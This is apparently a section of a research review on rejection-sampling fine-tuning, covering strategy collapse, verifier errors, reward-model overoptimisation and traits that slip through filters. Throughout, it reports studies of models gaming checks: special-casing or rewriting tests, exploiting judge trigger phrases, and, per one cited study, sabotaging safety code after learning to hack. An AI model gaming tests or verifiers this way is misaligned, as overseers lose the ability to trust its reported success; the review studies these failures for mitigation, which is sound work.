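The loss is easier to trace when researchers know what a model saw in pretraining. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions. One set used Python functions, another code between special markers, and the third ordinary prose. The researchers could therefore recognise the format of each answer during later training on GSM8K.

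With PPO, the smaller model switched almost entirely to Python functions within one pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. Runs with GRPO also settled on one format, but their accuracy often collapsed briefly first.

The format that came to dominate wasn't always the most common or the most accurate at the start. In one run, 62% of the model's initial answers used marked code and 28% used Python functions, yet Python functions came to dominate. With twice as much marked code in pretraining, marked code dominated despite its lower initial accuracy, and overall accuracy fell. The larger models usually ended up answering in prose. Selection by initial accuracy alone therefore cannot explain every run, perhaps because accuracy within each format also changes during training.

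In the paper's appendix, Zhao and colleagues report that expert iteration shifted the models only mildly towards one format, but also improved them less than PPO did. They drew 64 rollouts per problem, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones, for three rounds with the smaller models and two with the larger. From one starting model, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while expert iteration stayed below 45%.

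Zhao and colleagues suggest that restarting from the original model in each round slowed the shift, but they did not test this against continuing from the latest model. Removing duplicates may also have preserved variety, and a model that has learned less has usually changed less. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy would show whether expert iteration preserves more formats or is at an earlier stage of the same process.

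### Human data and competing rewards

Keeping human data in every round has the strongest theoretical support. If a fifth of each training set is human data that uses strategy B 10% of the time, a model that learns the set exactly will use B at least 2% of the time. Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general limit on how far the model can drift, but only if curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of outputs people choose among. That threshold is 25% when $K$ is 4 but only about 1.6% when $K$ is 64, and most RFT pipelines use a far larger share of curated outputs than 1.6%.

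Larger shares of curated data can still work in practice. In the image experiment that rewarded the classifier's confidence, training on one-third curated images kept the classes roughly balanced while still raising the reward. In simulations from *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), models recovered the true distribution when the share of real data stayed fixed or shrank slowly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from curators who deliberately made bad selections. Human data also protects only the strategies it contains, so if every human solution uses strategy A, the data does not protect strategy B.

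Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that variety can survive without real data if selection alternates at random between two rewards. Suppose one reward favours A, the other favours B, and the first applies in a fraction $q$ of selections. If each reward gives little credit to what the other favours, A's share approaches $q$, whatever its starting value. The starting model must already produce both, and the theory assumes unlimited data and exact learning. The method protects only differences that some reward recognises.

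The theory treats these rewards as fixed, but people's tastes may change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this feedback and finds that it can make preferences drift and reduce variety. It proposes steering the outcome by choosing the reference data and its share together.

### Restarts, temperature and balancing strategies

There is only weak evidence that restarting from the original model preserves variety. The Echo Chamber experiments are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the effect of restarting. In theory, a model that fits its training data exactly learns the same distribution wherever it starts, so restarting helps only because real training doesn't reach an exact fit. Restarting does limit how much fine-tuning any one model receives. That may matter, because *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language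 Models* (2025) found that longer SFT led Gemma-2-2B to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

A higher sampling temperature makes rare strategies more likely to enter the data. If a single token decided between strategies A and B, a temperature of 1.5 would raise B's probability from 10% to 19% and lower the chance of missing it in eight samples from 43% to 19%. But a higher temperature affects every token, so it also produces more mistakes and may vary the wording more than the approach. For reinforcement learning, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a higher temperature only delays the fall in entropy.

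*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) compared raising the temperature with asking the model for different strategies. With the second method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct first proposed several strategies for a programming problem, either as a list or as the branches of a tree. It then wrote a solution for each strategy, which was given as a hidden instruction. Training used only problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table gives average results on equally difficult problems from two other benchmarks.

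| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Correct answers from 4 samples at temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Correct answers from 64 samples at temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Correct answers from 4 samples, tree of strategies | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
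| Correct answers from 4 samples, list of strategies | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Wrong answers from 4 samples, list of strategies | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

Raising the temperature helped more than drawing sixteen times as many samples, but asking for a list of strategies first helped far more than either. Even wrong answers written from such a list made better training data than correct answers from ordinary sampling. On problems this hard, the variety of approaches apparently mattered more than the correctness filter, though planning an approach first could also have improved the reasoning itself. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the strategies would persist over several.

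Teams can also balance strategies after sampling. If a team keeps one example of each strategy whenever both appear, the training set contains equal numbers of A and B. A model that reproduced this balance exactly would miss one of them in its next eight samples less than 1% of the time. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested a similar idea in board games and found that training on several optimal moves per position partly prevented the loss of variety. *DIVE* (2025) selects varied examples from a pool of outputs from all rounds. This kept more variety than ordinary selection in every round, and the difference grew over time. Both results support balancing, but the team must be able to tell strategies apart, which is easier for game moves than for mathematical arguments.

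Balancing prompts doesn't have the same effect. Keeping one random solution per prompt stops easy problems from dominating the data, but in the two-strategy example it leaves each problem with a single strategy, which is B only 10% of the time. A stricter cap therefore loses variety faster in this example, unless the team chooses which solutions to keep.

Reinforcement learning can instead correct for lost variety through the reward. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that such a correction needs to apply only to correct outputs. Their method improved both accuracy and variety in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A KL penalty is less targeted, and its effect in the Echo Chamber experiments depended on the algorithm. With a stronger penalty, PPO kept some prose answers and a stable pass@64 at similar accuracy,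 but GRPO still settled on one format.

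## Experiments on errors and unwanted traits that pass the filter

A training set can keep all its variety and still teach a model the wrong thing, because filters accept some bad outputs. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct rollout and 2% of wrong ones. At a pass rate of $p$, the share of wrong rollouts among those it accepts is

$$\frac{0.02\,(1-p)}{p + 0.02\,(1-p)}$$

The table also gives the result for a weaker verifier that accepts 10% of wrong rollouts.

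| Pass rate | Wrong share if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong rollouts | Wrong share if it accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 91% |

Hard prompts therefore contribute most of the wrong rollouts that pass the filter. Given 100 rollouts each for prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05, a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong rollouts lets through on average 0.2 for the easy prompt and 1.9 for the hard one. About 2.2% of the combined set is then wrong. A cap of five rollouts per prompt raises this to about 14%, because it mostly discards correct rollouts from the easy prompt. Other ways of giving hard prompts a larger share, such as drawing more samples for them, also raise the error rate. A prompt that the model never solves would still supply about four examples from 192 rollouts, all of them wrong.

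### Measured error rates

Whether 2% is realistic depends on the kind of verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. Rule-based answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. But they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that most of the false rejections it measured came from trivial differences, such as a trailing full stop or line break.

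False rejections also increase the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong, because they remove only correct ones. At a pass rate of 0.05, if a verifier accepts 2% of wrong rollouts and all correct ones, 28% of the accepted rollouts are wrong. If it accepts only 35% of correct rollouts, that share rises to 52%. The 99% figure also depends on the pass rate, so the same checker could do much worse on problems that the model rarely solves.

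Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two verifiers on 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH-500 problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones, while the language-model judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. Since 168 is about a third of all the answers, the judge accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

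Unit tests also miss errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. When people inspected such programs, only about half were wrong. In another study, a program that searched for loopholes found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. That figure comes from a deliberate search, so an ordinary model would produce such patches less often.

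Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning are another source of error. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported such reasoning in about 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers to MATH problems, and in 30% at the hardest level. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the share fell as models became more accurate but levelled off at about 20%. The two studies used different models and judged the reasoning differently, so their figures don't form a trend.

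*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger models on 32 questions for which a baseline model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so typical rates should be lower. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers with faulty reasoning across models, datasets and decoding methods, and argues that they may limit self-improvement. Setlur and colleagues' experiment with inserted bad steps supports that concern.

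### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

A training set with 28% wrong answers can still improve a model if the errors are random. Let $a$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct rollout and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The overall acceptance rate is $f + (a-f)p$, and its gradient is

$$(a-f)\,\nabla p$$

With $a = 1$ and $f = 0.02$, the average update on fresh samples points in the right direction with 98% of its normal strength, at any pass rate. Training reverses only if the verifier accepts wrong rollouts more often than correct ones.

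Repeated filtering also removes random errors. If a model learned the accepted distribution exactly, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $a/f$, which is 50 here. A pass rate of 5% would rise to 72% after one round and 99% after two. If instead the 2% of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts were all of one kind, which it accepts every time, the pass rate would still reach 72% after one round but then stay there, because the verifier would accept all the remaining errors.

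Gupta and Joshi conclude that this difference matters more than the error rate. In one of the studies they reviewed, PPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the simple formula doesn't predict every run.

Exploitable errors can do far more damage. In controlled arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because correct answers earned more reward. In another study, standard opening phrases easily caused a judge model to make errors, and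 the policy trained with it learned to output just "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

Hard prompts may help such triggers spread. Suppose a trigger appears in 0.1% of outputs, and those outputs always pass. It makes up only 0.2% of accepted rollouts on a prompt where 50% of other outputs pass, but 9% on a prompt where 1% of them pass. Once the model has learned the trigger on hard prompts, it may use it on easy ones too.

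Not every systematic error leads to collapse. According to Gupta and Joshi, flawed MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2, and the number of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. A policy can learn a flaw's trigger only if it can produce that trigger often enough.

### Over-optimisation of a reward model

A reward model is especially easy to exploit because it scores every output, and its errors can give a mediocre output a high score. Selecting harder for high scores eventually selects for these errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model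 and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

For both best-of-$n$ selection and PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, for example, the gold score is 1.15 with 64 rollouts, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.20 with 22,000. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first 64 rollouts, and the risk grows with further selection.

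PPO's gold score rose and later fell at much larger KL divergences than best-of-$n$'s, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. At equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues did not fine-tune a policy on the best-of-$n$ winners, so their comparison applies to RFT only as far as the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of those winners.

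Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much preference data a given amount of selection needs. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $q$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. If $qM$ is 10, the second term is about 3.0. Best-of-56 already reaches a KL divergence of 3.0, so drawing more rollouts cannot raise the bound.

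They tested how the peak true reward depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and sampled up to 8,192 rollouts per prompt. The peak true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when $M$ increases 500-fold. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

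The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-$n$ with idealised KL-penalised reinforcement learning. But they reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy, so the test leaves out any exploits that a policy discovers during training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, also overoptimise, following the same kind of curve as PPO. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that best-of-$n$ selection was more prone to reward hacking when the preference labels were noisy or few.

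One round of RFT usually involves modest selection. Best-of-30, the upper end of Meta's usual range for Llama 3, corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.4. Three perfectly learned rounds against the same reward model would equal best-of-27,000, with a divergence of about 9.2. Meta trained a new reward model for each round, which probably limited how far the policy could exploit any one reward model's errors.

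### Unwanted traits in acceptable samples

A trained model can acquire an unwanted trait even when every sample passes a careful check. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with programming tasks that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, a model had to write a special case for the incorrect one, which counted as a hack. GPT-4o-mini was first told to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time.

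The researchers drew ten solutions per task, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a judge model and manual checks, which left 146 examples. They removed the original instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples. On new tasks from the same distribution, the model hacked significantly more often than it had before fine-tuning. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, fine-tuning on the honest solutions reduced hacking.

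The reasoning before each solution is a likely explanation. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the retained examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out the incorrect one in 20%. Training on these examples without the instruction in the prompt taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted. The experiment did not test this explanation directly by training on the code alone.

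Among other models, the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain hacking in frontier models. The mechanism is relevant to RFT methods that remove part of the prompt after sampling, such as STaR, which stores its reasoning without the hint, and Gurung and colleagues' method, which uses hidden strategy instructions.

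Some traits can pass through data that has no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They used a filter to keep only correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student model on them without the instruction. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. They called this subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

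Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. They trained on 10,000 number sequences and varied the rank of LoRA, which limits how complex the update can be. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. At rank 32, removing the system prompt in the test lowered the preference from 50.4% to 12.9%.

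Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and they could not examine the fine-tuning method behind OpenAI's models, so the explanation in their paper's title may not cover every case. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer to tokens on which the teacher and student would make different predictions. Excluding those tokens from the loss eliminated the effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reproduced the transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but the strength of the transfer depended heavily on how the teacher had been fine-tuned. Training the student for longer could strengthen the transfer, but it made the student worse at language modelling.

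Researchers mainly expect subliminal transfer between models with the same base. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports an effect that carried over to other base models, and concludes from this that the effect was not purely subliminal. In RFT, the model that generates the data and the model trained on it usually do share a base.

### Which failures depend on the training method

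Errors in the reward affect both RFT and policy-gradient algorithms. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer, both methods make that answer more likely. The effect can be strong in GRPO, which gives a false positive an advantage of +2.65 when it is the only accepted answer in a group of eight.

The main difference is that one round of RFT can only select exploits the sampling model already produces, while a policy-gradient run keeps sampling as the policy changes and so can find new ones. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a policy learned to fool a judge, mostly with empty outputs, and 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed. Iterated RFT could also find new exploits, but it would have fewer chances. None of these experiments compares RFT and GRPO on the same flawed verifier, so the size of the difference is unknown.

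Errors and unwanted traits can go unnoticed while the reward rises. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, so its score could not detect the padding when the model learned to cite eight features where three would do.

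A pass/fail filter does not, however, change the share of samples that show a trait unrelated to the reward. If a model shows such a trait in 5% of its outputs, training it on its own fresh samples with either method will, on average, leave that rate at 5%. If the samples come from another model that shows the trait 40% of the time, imitating them exactly raises the rate to 40%.

The source of the samples therefore matters more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. If a team samples from a checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning and then retrains the original base model on those samples, as DeepSeek did for R1, the base model could pick up the checkpoint's traits. On-policy distillation doesn't remove this risk. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it transferred preferences in fewer training steps than imitating the teacher's numbers did.

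### Auditing the data before training

A team can remove errors from a fixed dataset before any model learns from them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. Their version of the Countdown puzzle gives a model a solution file and a test file, and the model can cheat by rewriting either one. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. The model had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190.

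Models fine-tuned on this dataset almost never cheated before GRPO, so evaluating them then would not have revealed the risk of later cheating. GRPO with a reward for passing the tests led the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to cheat in 96% of its answers. Without the fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning did not teach it to cheat. Qwen3-8B also became a frequent cheater after fine-tuning and GRPO, while Llama-3.1-8B did not.

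Khalifa and colleagues then removed every cheating example and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, more than with any other measure they tried. They also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, varying the proportion that showed cheating. Models trained on sets with 10% or 20% cheating examples began to cheat sooner than those trained on sets with 5%.

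Finding such examples by hand takes a fairly large sample. If 1.2% of a dataset is bad, 100 random examples contain at least one bad example about 70% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 250. Auditing hard prompts is more efficient. At the 28% contamination in the opening example, ten accepted rollouts would include at least one error 96% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that they could use one audit of 16 samples per programming task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. They also report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

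An audit also needs information that the original verifier did not have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that it is impossible to identify which accepted rollouts are wrong from the prompts, rollouts and verifier labels alone, even with a complete record of them. In *Countdown-Code*, an exact check of the arithmetic supplied the missing information. For open-ended writing, people or an independent judge would have to supply it.

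Reading the outputs can miss problems even when the reader judges each one correctly. The data for *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* was inspected and published, but training on its honest solutions still increased hacking. A reader could at least have noticed the reasoning about tests in that data, whereas nobody could spot a preference for wolves in a list of numbers. When reading isn't enough, teams can compare the trained model's behaviour with the original model's, and use the same prompt for sampling and training.

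### Other mitigations and their evidence

A second verifier can remove many false positives with little extra compute, because it only has to check rollouts that the first one accepted. If two verifiers each accept 2% of wrong rollouts and their errors are independent, only 0.04% of wrong rollouts pass both. At a pass rate of 0.05, the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong then falls from 28% to 0.8%. However, real judges make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

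*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that verifiers that directly classify an answer resist exploitation much better than those that write out a judgement. Some of the model-based verifiers that were most accurate on a fixed test were also easier to exploit during training, so high test accuracy is not enough. The paper recommends rule-based checkers where they work well, and a combination of rules and models elsewhere.

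Training a judge on known exploits reduces false positives but doesn't eliminate them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this training reduced the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Penalties for detected cheating also worked in *Countdown-Code*, bringing cheating below 20% while the model continued to improve at the real task. Instructions not to modify the tests suppressed cheating faster, but a strict version reduced genuine success to zero. The penalty requires only a program that detects changes to the files, whereas cleaning the dataset requires a reliable one-time check of every example.

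*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined the usual reward with a second reward, learned from demonstrations, that favours outputs resembling them. On the same puzzle, the method nearly matched training on the true reward and produced very little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The demonstrations still have to be mostly good, and the paper doesn't claim that the method always prevents hacking.

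According to Khalifa and colleagues, a 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety code. In a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom saw low rates of misalignment on all but one test, with fairly wide error bars. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop hacking from spreading into other behaviour. Researchers tell the model during training that it may exploit the loophole, then remove that permission. In *Countdown-Code*, this nearly eliminated cheating in later use but reduced genuine success early in training.

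Teaching the same idea through documents did not work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and found that the documents did not protect the model from becoming misaligned after it learned to hack.
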